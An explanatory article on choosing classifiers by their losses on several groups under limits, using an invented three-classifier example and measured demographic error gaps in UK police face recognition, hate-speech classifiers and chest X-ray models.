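# Choosing a classifier by its losses on several groups, under limits on those losses

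## What does it mean to choose a classifier by its losses on several groups?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, most often two, such as loan applications to grant and applications to refuse. Computer programs learn such rules from past cases for which someone has recorded the true class, or label. A loss measures how badly the rule does on a case. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of wrong decisions. Most training methods look for the classifier with the lowest average loss over all cases.

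The decision-maker can instead average separately over several groups of cases, such as women and men, or the patients of different hospitals. With K groups, a classifier c has K group losses, each between 0 and 1. Together they form its loss vector:

ℓ(c) = (ℓ_1(c), ..., ℓ_K(c))

Constrained group-objective optimisation is the task of choosing a classifier by its loss vector, the list of its losses on each group. The decision-maker minimises one function of this vector while keeping another function of it within a limit.

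In an invented example, group A has 80% of the cases, group B has the other 20%, and the decision-maker has three classifiers to choose from.

| Classifier | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| c2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| c3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average weights each group by its size, so for c1 it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16.

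The decision-maker may also use a randomised classifier, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) defines as a probability distribution over ordinary classifiers. For each case, it draws one classifier from the distribution and applies it. Its loss on a group is the average of the classifiers' losses on that group, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing between c1 and c2 with equal probability therefore gives the loss vector (0.125, 0.35), which none of the three classifiers has alone. These extra vectors sometimes allow a better compromise. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition in which the probabilities may depend on the features of the case.

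### Groups can overlap and can depend on the true label

The groups can overlap. *Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018), which sets up the general problem, allows a person to belong to several groups at once, for example one defined by sex and another by race. The overall average loss is then no longer a size-weighted sum of the group losses, because that sum counts some people more than once. The whole population can instead be included as one more group, with its average loss as another entry in the vector.

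A group can also depend on the true label. The main example in the 2018 paper is a bank that approves or refuses loans. Each applicant is a woman or a man, and each would either repay or default, which makes four groups. The loss on each group is a familiar error rate:

- women who would default: the share the bank approves, which is the false positive rate for women;
- women who would repay: the share the bank refuses, which is the false negative rate for women;
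- men who would default: the false positive rate for men;
- men who would repay: the false negative rate for men.

With the groups in that order, a bank that approves everyone has the loss vector (1, 0, 1, 0), and a bank that refuses everyone has (0, 1, 0, 1). Adding race, with two values, would double the number of groups to eight.

These four numbers and the size of each group are enough to calculate many other quantities. Suppose a quarter of the women would default, and the classifier has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a false negative rate of 0.12 for women. Their error rate is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.14, and their approval rate is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.88 = 0.71. A decision-maker who cares about approval rates can therefore write that concern as a function of the loss vector, even though an approval is not in itself an error.

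A group's membership cannot depend on the classifier's decisions, a condition that Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly in their framework. "Applicants whom the bank approved" is not a valid group, because its members change from one classifier to another. The share of approved women who repay therefore cannot be a group's loss. It can still enter the problem as a ratio of quantities computed from the four rates, but this makes the function more awkward.

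The classifier can make decisions without data on group membership, which Alabi and colleagues require only for training. In their loan example, the law may forbid the bank to decide by sex, but the bank can still compare sex-blind rules by their effects on women and men before it adopts one. The same formalism covers choices other than classifiers. For example, a firm choosing sites for a fixed number of warehouses can treat the average distance from a group's customers to their nearest site as that group's loss.

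### Why a list of losses has no single minimum

Loss vectors, unlike single losses, can't always be ranked. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) compares them using the standard test, Pareto dominance. One loss vector dominates another if no group has a higher loss under it and at least one group has a lower loss. In the invented example, c1 dominates c3 because its loss is lower for A and equal for B, and c2 dominates c3 because its loss is lower for both groups. Neither c1 nor c2 dominates the other, because moving from c1 to c2 raises A's loss by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.10.

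To choose between c1 and c2, the decision-maker needs an objective f, a function that turns the loss vector into one number. The data do not determine which f is right. If f is the average loss over all cases, c1 is better, with 0.16 against 0.18 for c2. If f is the average of the group losses, counting each group equally whatever its size, c2 is better, with 0.225 against 0.25 for c1. If f is the largest group loss, which is the minimax objective, c2 is also better, with 0.30 against 0.40.

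### The formal problem

With an objective f and a constraint function g, the decision-maker solves:

minimise f(ℓ(c)) over the allowed classifiers c, subject to g(ℓ(c)) ≤ 0

Alabi and colleagues (2018) posed the problem with a general f and showed how to absorb a limit into it. In *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019, revised 2021), Alabi named and explicitly defined the version with a limit, and credited the 2018 paper with the idea.

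In a typical example, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020, *Minimax Group Fairness*) minimise the overall error while keeping every group's loss at or below a chosen level γ. Here f is the average loss, and g is the largest group loss minus γ. With γ = 0.30 in the invented example, c1 and c3 break the limit on B, as does any mixture that sometimes draws one of them, so the answer is c2.

Alabi's definition does not demand an exact solution. It fixes a tolerance α > 0 and accepts any classifier ĉ that meets two conditions:

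f(ℓ(ĉ)) ≤ f* + α

g(ℓ(ĉ)) ≤ α

Here f* is the lowest value of f among the classifiers that satisfy the limit exactly. The slack is there because training routines find only nearly optimal classifiers and because, as Alabi and colleagues remark, no finite sample can confirm that an error rate is exactly zero.

The size of α can change which classifiers the definition admits. With the limit still at 0.30, f* = 0.18. If α = 0.02, the definition rules out c1, whose loss on B is 0.10 over the limit. If α = 0.10, it admits c1, which exceeds the limit by exactly the permitted amount and has a lower average loss (0.16) than any classifier that obeys the limit. A decision-maker who cannot accept a loss above 0.30 can set the limit at 0.30 − α instead, but only if some classifier can meet that limit. In the invented example none can, since no classifier or mixture brings B's loss below 0.30.

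### Several limits in one function

The definition has only one constraint function, yet it can hold any number of limits. The method is to write each limit as an excess, meaning the amount by which a loss overshoots its ceiling, and to let g be the largest excess. If the largest is at most zero, they all are. Suppose the decision-maker wants a loss of at most 0.20 on A and at most 0.30 on B:

g(ℓ) = max(ℓ_A − 0.20, ℓ_B − 0.30)

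This gives 0.10 for c1, 0 for c2 and 0.20 for c3, so only c2 passes.

The maximum is essential. Alabi's paper offers the sum of the excesses as an alternative when it translates standard fairness limits into this form, but the two are not equivalent. For c1 the sum is −0.10 + 0.10 = 0, so c1 would pass, because its room to spare on A cancels its breach on B. The sum is even worse for a parity limit, which caps the difference between groups in some rate. Such a limit consists of two opposite inequalities. Adding them cancels the rates and leaves only a constant, so every classifier passes.

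Limits can also compare groups with one another. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026) limits each group's loss to at most a margin τ above the unweighted average of the group losses. With τ = 0.10, c1 fails because B's loss is 0.15 above the average of 0.25. c2 passes with an excess of 0.075. c3 has no excess and also passes, even though it is far worse than c1 for A and no better for B.

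### Convex and Lipschitz functions

Most of the theory makes assumptions about the shape of f and g, and two of them come up constantly.

A function is convex if its graph, like a bowl, never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The average loss is convex because its graph is flat, so the line lies on it. The largest group loss is convex too. For example, the loss vectors (0.10, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.10) both have a largest loss of 0.40, but at their midpoint, (0.25, 0.25), the largest loss is 0.25, which is below the line.

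Reasonable objectives can fail this test. Alabi and colleagues imagine a delivery firm that gains more from cutting a group's average wait from two hours to one than from 48 hours to 47. The sum of the square roots of the waiting times reflects this preference, since the first cut lowers the square root by about 0.41 and the second by about 0.07. But the graph of a square root arches above the string, so this objective fails the test. A search that keeps going downhill on a bowl always leads to the lowest level, but on an arched or bumpy surface it can get stuck in a hollow that is not the deepest.

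A function is Lipschitz if its steepness has a limit. More precisely, f is L-Lipschitz if moving the loss vector by a distance d never changes f by more than L × d. A fixed penalty that applies as soon as B's loss passes 0.30 breaks this condition, because the full penalty appears at once. This is awkward in practice because the decision-maker only has estimates of the group losses, and a tiny error in an estimate could completely change the verdict. The square root also breaks the condition, because its slope grows without limit near zero. A small change to the function is often enough to fix the problem. One loan objective in the 2018 paper jumps at the rule that refuses everybody, and Alabi and colleagues remove the jump by adding a constant to the error counts.

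Taking a maximum preserves both properties. If every separate limit is convex and Lipschitz, so is the single g that combines them.

### Dividing by the group or by the whole dataset

Papers in this area use ℓ_k for two different numbers, and a reader who misses this can badly misread a result. Diana and colleagues divide the total loss of a group's members by the size of the group. Sun and colleagues use the population version of this, the expected loss given that a case belongs to the group. The error rates in the 2018 paper are also within-group rates. Alabi instead divides by n, the size of the entire dataset.

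Suppose a group has 1% of the n cases and the classifier gets all of them wrong. The group's loss is 1 if we divide the number of errors in the group by the group's size, and 0.01 if we divide it by n.

Multiplying each loss in the invented example by the group's share of the cases gives the figures under Alabi's convention. The vector becomes (0.08, 0.08) for c1, (0.12, 0.06) for c2 and (0.32, 0.08) for c3. The two entries for c1 are equal, although a member of B is four times as likely as a member of A to get a wrong decision. Classifier c1 now has the smallest maximum, whereas c2 had it under the within-group convention. Limits also change meaning. A ceiling of 0.05 on every entry doesn't restrict a group with less than 5% of the cases, and a tolerance α of 0.02 on B's entry amounts to 0.10 within the group.

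Alabi's paper is inconsistent on this point, since its worked example on equalised odds (equal false positive and true positive rates across groups) uses within-group rates. Dividing by n is convenient in a paper about protecting personal data, because replacing one record then changes any entry by at most 1/n, however small the group is, and privacy proofs rely on bounds of that kind. Within-group losses are more informative about how a small group fares, and the table uses them for both A and B.

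### Group limits and limits on individual cases

A group's loss is an average, so it doesn't show which members bear the errors. Under c2, 30% of the decisions about members of B are wrong. The loss vector would be the same whether those errors were spread across the group or all fell on the people of one town. Making the town its own group would reveal the difference, but someone would have to think of doing so.

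In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) set a stricter limit, requiring the loss to stay under its ceiling on practically every case. They point out that averages become even less reliable when there are several requirements. If a classifier must meet two requirements and each fails on a different half of the cases, no case satisfies both, yet each requirement may look acceptable on average. The training method in *Feasible Learning* (2025) doesn't use the average at all and only requires the loss on each example to stay below a bound.

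Limits on individual cases need a graded loss, such as one based on the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the loss could only be 0 or 1, any limit below 1 on every case would forbid all mistakes. These limits are also harder to guarantee from a sample, because the sample may not include a rare kind of case where the limit is difficult to meet. Boero and colleagues show that, for this reason, the usual conditions for learning from samples are not sufficient here, and they relax the limits on a few cases to recover a guarantee.

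The gap between the two approaches narrows as the groups get smaller. Alabi and colleagues note that when f is convex, there can be as many as one group per customer.

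## Why is a low average loss not enough?

Alabi and colleagues note that most training methods minimise the average loss partly because other objectives are harder to compute. The average is a sensible measure if errors matter equally wherever they fall and future cases resemble past ones. It is a poor measure if the decision-maker cares which groups bear the errors (a question of fairness) or if each group's share of cases may change once the classifier is in use (a question of robustness).

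### A small group barely moves the average

If the groups don't overlap and together include everyone, the average loss is

p_1 ℓ_1(c) + ... + p_K ℓ_K(c)

where p_k is group k's share of the cases. A group with 1% of the cases can never add more than 0.01 to this sum.

The shares also determine how much a change in one group's loss offsets a change in another's. In the invented example, A has four times as many cases as B, so a fall of 0.01 in A's loss offsets a rise of up to 0.04 in B's. c1 therefore has a lower average loss than c2, although replacing c2 with c1 raises B's loss by twice as much as it lowers A's. A training routine that isn't given group membership can make the same trade, because the data already contain the groups in those proportions.

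Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether fairness requires equal losses or only a lower loss for the worst-off group. Either way, the decision-maker needs to know each group's loss, not just the average.

### Measured gaps in real classifiers

Police in the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face from, say, a CCTV recording. They run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the search software, which Cognitec makes. The software gives each photograph in the database a similarity score and lists those scoring above a threshold.

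The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. Asian, Black and White women and men each made up a sixth of the database. In 3,914 searches the person was not in the database, so any match was an error. In another 3,513 the person was in the database.

| Person in the searched photo | Searches with a wrong match (threshold 0.8) | Searches that found the right person (threshold 0.9) |
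|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7% | 91.9% |
| White | 0.04% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The average of 2.7% is a poor estimate for almost every group in the table. The samples are small, with only 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points. Their exact figure is therefore uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between it and the 0.4% for Black men. The harm falls on the innocent person whose custody picture comes up, not on the person in the searched photo, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group.

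At a threshold of 0.9 the software made no false matches, but it missed more of the people who were in the database, and it missed some groups more often than others. At 0.85 the gaps between groups were small for both kinds of error. The software returned a wrong match in 0.2% of searches overall and 1.2% of those for Black women, and it found the right person 97.4% of the time. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and were allowed to use the biased one.

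Officers must check every match by eye before acting on it, which should catch many errors. But an inspection report found that some officers rely too heavily on matches, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

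Higher accuracy alone does not close such gaps. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) compares eight face recognisers. On real photographs, a commercial system that forensic laboratories use falsely matched Indian faces, its worst group, 8.7 times as often as White faces, its best. The ratio for the seven open-source systems was between 2.8 and 3.6. In the wider study, which relied mainly on computer-generated faces, the newer recognisers were more accurate than the older ones but no fairer.

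Language models show gaps of this kind when used as classifiers. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests four of them on hate speech by changing only the target of a hateful statement. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. Yet two of them missed hate against women more often than identical hate against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points, and one had a similar shortfall for immigrants.

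The headline figure can stay so high because one group among several may have little effect on it. If women were one of seven equally large target groups, a miss rate 8.3 points higher for women would raise the overall miss rate by about 1.2 points and lower balanced accuracy by only 0.6. The study attributes the differences in false positives to the make-up of the test set, so not every gap it found reflects on the models.

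In medicine, a group's average error can hide poor detection of disease. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* evaluates a model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, was 0.32 lower for Asian than for White patients and 0.46 lower at ages 18–44 than at 65–74. In both lower-sensitivity groups, the model was better at recognising healthy patients, and the disease was rarer. When few members of a group are ill, a model can miss most of them and still have a low error rate for the group. The loss vector shows this only if ill and healthy patients count as separate groups.

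Gaps between groups are not always large. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 showed mostly modest differences between women and men when reading chest X-rays.

### The worst mix of groups is the worst group

Suppose now that the decision-maker has no concern for fairness and wants only a low average loss on future cases. The training data may come from one city and the users from another, or the customers may grow younger. Let q_k be group k's share of the cases after deployment. If the loss within each group stays the same, the new average is q_1 ℓ_1 + ... + q_K ℓ_K. No group loss exceeds the largest one, and the shares add up to 1, so

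q_1 ℓ_1 + ... + q_K ℓ_K ≤ (q_1 + ... + q_K) × max_k ℓ_k = max_k ℓ_k

The new average reaches this ceiling when the worst group makes up the whole population. Therefore

max over all mixes q of (q_1 ℓ_1 + ... + q_K ℓ_K) = max_k ℓ_k

Minimising the worst average loss over all mixes of the groups is the same as minimising the largest group loss. A decision-maker may therefore choose this minimax objective out of concern for the worst-off group or because the mix of groups is uncertain. Training methods based on this equality are called group distributionally robust optimisation.

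In the invented example, if b is B's share of the cases, the average loss is 0.10 + 0.30b for c1 and 0.15 + 0.15b for c2. These averages are equal when b = 1/3.

| B's share of cases | Average loss of c1 | Average loss of c2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20% (the training data) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 33.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Considering every possible mix is very cautious. If the decision-maker knows that B will never exceed 30% of the cases, the worst average loss is 0.19 for c1 and 0.195 for c2, so c1 is better even in the worst case. The objective is then the largest average loss over the mixes that could occur, which is still a convex function of the loss vector.

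The police software's average loss can change greatly with the mix of people searched, even though the classifier stays the same. At a threshold of 0.7, the National Physical Laboratory put the chance that a search for someone outside the database returns a wrong match at 0.34 if all six combinations of sex and ethnicity are equally common among the searched faces. The chance is 0.15 with the ethnic mix of England and Wales, 0.13 with the mix of people whom police arrest, and 0.72 if every search is for a Black woman.

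### Gaps between groups limit the damage from a new mix

A smaller change in the mix does less harm, and the gaps between the group losses determine how much. Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, express this in one number. They give each group g a weight w(g) between 0 and 1. The maximum weighted loss discrepancy, D for short, is the largest value over all groups of

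w(g) × |loss of g − average loss|

For fairness, D limits how far any group's loss can be from the average, since the gap for group g is at most D / w(g). For robustness, D limits how much the average loss can rise when the mix of groups changes. If group g's share rises from p to w(g) and the rest of the population keeps its proportions, the new average is at most the old average plus D.

The proof is short. Raising the share from p to w changes the average by

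(w − p) / (1 − p) × (loss of g − average loss)

The fraction is never larger than w, because w is at most 1. So the average rises by at most w times the gap, which is at most D.

Suppose A and B both have a weight of 0.8 in the invented example. Under c1, B has the larger gap, 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24, so D = 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192. If B's share rises to 80%, the average can be no higher than 0.16 + 0.192 = 0.352, and it is actually 0.34. For c2, D is 0.096, the bound is 0.276 and the actual average is 0.27. c2 has smaller gaps than c1, and its average is higher than c1's today but lower after the change.

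Khani and colleagues also apply the measure without a list of groups, counting every possible set of cases as a group. If all these groups have equal weight, no sample is large enough to estimate D, because a badly served group may be too small to appear in it. So they let the weight shrink with the group's size, for instance by making it the square root of the group's share. With D = 0.1, a group with 25% of the cases then has a loss within 0.2 of the average. For a group with 1%, the limit is 1, which has no effect when losses lie between 0 and 1. The protection is therefore weakest for the smallest groups, which also barely affect the average.

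Under these weights, the worst group consists of the cases with either the highest or the lowest losses, so sorting the cases is enough to find it. But if the loss can only be 0 or 1 and the average is below one half, that group is all the misclassified cases, and D depends only on the average loss. The version without a list of groups is therefore informative only for graded losses, such as those based on predicted probabilities. For those, Khani and colleagues show that D, under the square-root weights, never exceeds the standard deviation of the losses. In experiments on four datasets, they penalized the variance during training and could halve it with only a small rise in the average loss.

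### Changes and people that the named groups miss

A classifier's highest group loss limits its average loss over any mix of groups only while the loss within each group stays the same. Suppose B's loss of 0.30 under c2 is an average over two equal parts, with losses of 0.10 and 0.50. If the part with the higher loss grows to 90% of B, B's loss rises to 0.46, above the supposed worst case of 0.30.

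Conditions can change a group's loss even when its members stay the same. Geradts placed the same computer-generated people in several kinds of image and reset the threshold for each kind so that false matches stayed at 1 in 1,000. The commercial system failed to match 13.2% of same-person pairs in good-quality scenes and 44.0% in simulated video. False match rates hardly differed between ancestry groups on passport photos, but on video and CCTV stills the rate for Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian faces was double or triple the average.

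A classifier can also do badly on people who are not one of the named groups, such as the town whose residents bear all of B's errors. Khani and colleagues imagine a population in which colour and height are the sensitive attributes and some people wear hats. The classifier is wrong about everyone with a hat, but every group defined by colour or height has the average loss of 0.5, so the loss vector shows no gap.

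The same thing can happen at the intersection of two named groups. If the police test had reported only on each sex and each ethnicity, the highest rate of wrong matches at a threshold of 0.8 would have been the 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%, which can exceed the rate for every named group because searches for Black women alone are not a mix of those groups. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* describes similar evidence from chest X-rays, where gaps can be larger at intersections, including for Black female patients. Naming the intersections as groups solves this problem, but each further division leaves fewer cases for estimating each loss.

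## Which combinations of group losses can be reached?

Each classifier can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its group losses, with one axis per group. With two groups, the points lie in a square with sides from 0 to 1, and with K groups they lie in a K-dimensional cube. The achievable set is the region that the allowed classifiers cover, including randomised ones. In the invented example, it is the triangle with corners (0.10, 0.40), (0.15, 0.30) and (0.40, 0.40), which are the loss vectors of c1, c2 and c3.

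For a real family of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a certain size, nobody can draw this region. Alabi and colleagues point out that we don't know whether a network with a given pair of error rates exists. But a training routine can search for the classifier with the lowest loss under a chosen weighting of the groups, and each run finds one point at or near the edge of the region.

### Randomising makes the set convex

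Without randomising, the example has only three achievable points. If the decision-maker draws c2 with probability t and c1 otherwise, the loss vector is (0.10 + 0.05t, 0.40 − 0.10t), which traces the straight line from c1's losses to c2's as t goes from 0 to 1. Mixing any two randomised classifiers also gives the straight line between their loss vectors, because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. A set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points is convex, so the achievable set with randomising is convex, however irregular the classifiers are and even if the objective f is not convex.

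By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most K + 1 classifiers can produce any loss vector in the set. Suppose a mixture uses more. Its probabilities must satisfy K + 1 equations, one for each group's loss and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because there are more probabilities than equations, the decision-maker can shift probability between the classifiers, without changing any group's loss, until one classifier's probability reaches zero. Repeating this removes classifiers until K + 1 are left. At the edge of the set, K classifiers are enough, because the edge has one dimension fewer. With two groups, the decision-maker therefore needs at most three classifiers, and at most two for the best compromises.

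### The frontier and the weights that touch it

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable loss vectors at which no group's loss can be lowered without raising another's. In the example, it is the side of the triangle between c1 and c2.

Group weights provide a way to find it. Give A's loss a weight w_A and B's loss a weight w_B, neither of them negative. All loss vectors with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and a lower total moves the line towards the origin. The last line that still touches the achievable set touches it at the classifiers with the lowest weighted loss. In the example:

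- if w_A is more than twice w_B, the line touches c1;
- if w_A is less than twice w_B, it touches c2;
- if w_A is exactly twice w_B, it touches the whole side between them.

That is why the ordinary average, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, selects c1 and equal weights select c2.

If every weight is positive, the line touches only frontier points, because a vector that dominated a touched point would have a lower weighted loss. If a group's weight is zero, the line may also touch points off the frontier, because that group's loss does not affect the weighted loss. Since the set of reachable loss vectors is convex, every frontier point has non-negative weights whose line touches it.

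Minimising a weighted loss never requires randomising. As Alabi and colleagues observe, the weighted loss of a mixture of classifiers is an average of its members' weighted losses, so the best member does at least as well as the mixture.

Without randomising, the frontier can be non-convex. Suppose the decision-maker also has a classifier c4 with the loss vector (0.13, 0.36). None of the other three dominates it, so it is a sensible compromise among single classifiers. But it beats c1 only if w_A is less than 1.33 times w_B, and it beats c2 only if w_A is more than 3 times w_B. No weighting meets both conditions, so a decision-maker who trains with different weightings will not find c4. If randomising is allowed, missing c4 does not matter, because the even mix of c1 and c2, at (0.125, 0.35), is better for both groups.

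*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) describes a case with no dents, in which the family of models is convex and the losses are convex functions of the model's output, as the usual graded losses are. Averaging the coefficients of two linear models then gives a model at least as good for every group as tossing a coin between the two. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) uses this argument to show that, for two groups and strictly convex losses, varying one weight between 0 and 1 traces the entire frontier with non-random models. Randomising matters most when the loss counts right and wrong decisions, or when the average of two models is not itself a good model, as with neural networks.

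The frontier doesn't always include a point where the groups have equal losses. In the example, the only achievable vector with equal losses is c3's, which c2 dominates. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study decision-makers who want low losses but may also want a small gap. Their set of defensible choices can extend past the end of the Pareto frontier, here from c2 to c3. With two groups, this happens only if the same group has the lower loss at both groups' best points. A has the lower loss at both c1 and c2, so the example meets this condition.

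### What a limit costs

Suppose the decision-maker wants the lowest average loss with B's loss at most 0.35. Among single classifiers, only c2 meets the limit, with an average of 0.18. The even mix of c1 and c2 also meets it, and its average is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.17. No mixture has a lower average, because a larger share of c1 would exceed the limit and any share of c3 would raise the average.

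If the limit tightens from 0.35 to 0.34, the probability of c2 must rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the average loss rises from 0.170 to 0.172. The multiplier is the increase in average loss per unit of tightening, 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. In 1,000 cases, 800 of them from A, the tighter limit prevents two errors in B and causes four in A, a net increase of two.

| Limit on B's loss | Probability of c2 | Loss on A | Average loss | Multiplier |
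|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.170 | 0.2 |
| 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.172 | 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.180 | 0.2 or more |
| 0.25 | – | – | – | no solution |

A limit of 0.45 does not raise the loss being minimized, because c1 already satisfies it. Between 0.40 and 0.30, tightening the limit by a given amount always raises that loss by the same amount, because this part of the frontier is straight. On a curved frontier, the increase would grow steadily as the limit tightened.

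The multiplier is also an extra weight. Instead of forbidding a loss above 0.35, the decision-maker can charge 0.2 for each unit by which B's loss exceeds it, and minimise

0.8 ℓ_A + 0.2 ℓ_B + 0.2 (ℓ_B − 0.35)

The weights on the two groups are now 0.8 and 0.4, so c1 scores 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.24 and c2 scores the same, 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. Subtracting the constant 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 gives 0.17, the lowest average within the limit. With a smaller added weight on B's loss, c1 would have the lower score but exceed the limit, and with a larger one, c2 would have the lower score and B's loss would be lower than it needs to be.

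Training algorithms therefore search for the charge at which the tie occurs. At that charge, a weighted-loss minimiser may return c1 or c2, but neither solves the problem alone, so the decision-maker also needs the right proportions in which to mix them.

### Limits that no classifier can meet

A limit of 0.25 on B can't be met, because every point of the triangle has a loss of at least 0.30 on B. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the best response is still c2 however large the multiplier gets, and c2 exceeds the limit by 0.05. An algorithm that raises the multiplier whenever the limit is exceeded would never stop.

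Limits can also be feasible one at a time but not together. Suppose the decision-maker wants a loss of at most 0.12 on A and at most 0.32 on B. c1 meets the limit on A, and c2 meets the limit on B. But a mixture of the two needs at least 80% of c2 to bring B's loss down to 0.32, and A's loss is then at least 0.14. The weighted sum 2ℓ_A + ℓ_B shows that no other point in the triangle meets both limits either, because it is at least 0.60 throughout the triangle and meeting both limits would require it to be at most 2 × 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.56. One run of an exact weighted-loss minimiser, with weights 2 and 1, is enough to establish the 0.60 minimum.

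The risk grows with the number of limits. Agarwal and colleagues' method accepts several fairness definitions at once, but they warn that its guarantees become empty if the definitions contradict one another.

Before choosing a limit, the decision-maker can find the useful range. Diana and colleagues first compute the largest group loss of the minimax classifier, which is the lowest limit that all groups can meet. They then compute the largest group loss of the classifier with the lowest average loss. Limits above this value have no effect. In the example, the two values are 0.30 and 0.40. Solving the problem for several limits between them shows the trade-off between the average loss and the largest group loss.

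### The frontier depends on the classifiers and the features

A curve of this kind shows how much one group must lose for another to gain only for one family of classifiers, one set of features and one population. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explicitly defines the feasible set relative to a population and a set of algorithms. If further research produced a classifier c5 with the loss vector (0.09, 0.28), it would be better for both groups than c1 and c2, and the frontier would shrink to that single point. A limit of 0.30 on B's loss, which previously raised the average loss from 0.16 to 0.18, would no longer raise it.

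The features matter because a conflict often arises when the same information means different things in different groups. Liang and colleagues imagine a bank that knows how often borrowers change address. Frequent moves may be a good sign among people with high incomes, who move for better opportunities, but a bad sign among people with low incomes, who often move because of evictions. Any rule based on this feature alone serves one group at the expense of the other. A bank that also recorded the reason for each move could serve both better.

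With other features, there is no conflict between the groups. In another of their examples, the only feature is a score of 0 or 1, which is correct for three quarters of one group and two thirds of the other. Following the score gives the loss vector (1/4, 1/3), always giving the same answer gives (1/2, 1/2), and doing the opposite of the score gives (3/4, 2/3). These points lie on a straight line, so the achievable set is a line segment, and its lower end is best for both groups. The second group still has the higher loss there, but no other rule based on this score would reduce it.

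If group membership is a feature, a rule can apply c1 to A and c2 to B. This rule has the loss vector (0.10, 0.30) and an average loss of 0.14, lower than any mixture can reach.

A measured frontier also overstates the conflict between group losses if the training routine misses better classifiers. It shows what one set of tools can do on one dataset, so someone who cites it as evidence that fairness makes the trade-off unavoidable needs a further argument that no better features or classifiers exist.

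### The objection to deciding by lot

Under the even mix of c1 and c2, two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and so can one applicant who applies twice. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, also object that randomised classifiers are hard to test and debug, and that people can exploit them. If a randomised spam filter stops each message 99% of the time, a spammer can send hundreds of copies and expect a few to get through.

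*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects objections to equalising error rates by overriding some decisions at random. Such methods ignore information that the decision-maker already has, and the people they harm are picked by chance rather than because their cases were the most uncertain. The first objection is weaker against a mixture of c1 and c2, because both classifiers use the whole file, but the second still applies.

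How many people have their outcome decided by chance depends on how often the classifiers disagree, which can't be determined exactly from the loss vectors. Two classifiers disagree when one is wrong and the other is right. In group A, c1 is wrong on 10% of cases and c2 on 15%, so they disagree on 5% to 25% of cases. In group B, they disagree on 10% to 70%. Over all cases, chance would decide the outcome for between 6% and 34% of people.

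One reply is that lotteries can be fair. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's account of claims. Two patients who need the same kidney equally have equal claims to it. Giving each a chance respects both claims, whereas a fixed rule overrides one. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome proposes a weighted lottery that gives that patient a somewhat better chance. Funding agencies already use partial lotteries for research grants, as *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes. Supporters of these lotteries argue that they reduce arbitrariness among proposals close to the funding line.

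This argument covers scarce goods such as organs, jobs and grants. It has little force for medical diagnosis, where a chance of a correct answer would not satisfy anyone's claim. The lotteries it supports also give better chances to people with stronger claims, which a mixture of classifiers need not do. In the example, the limit on B sets the probability at 0.5, and every applicant on whom c1 and c2 disagree gets the same even chance, whether the case for approval is strong or weak.

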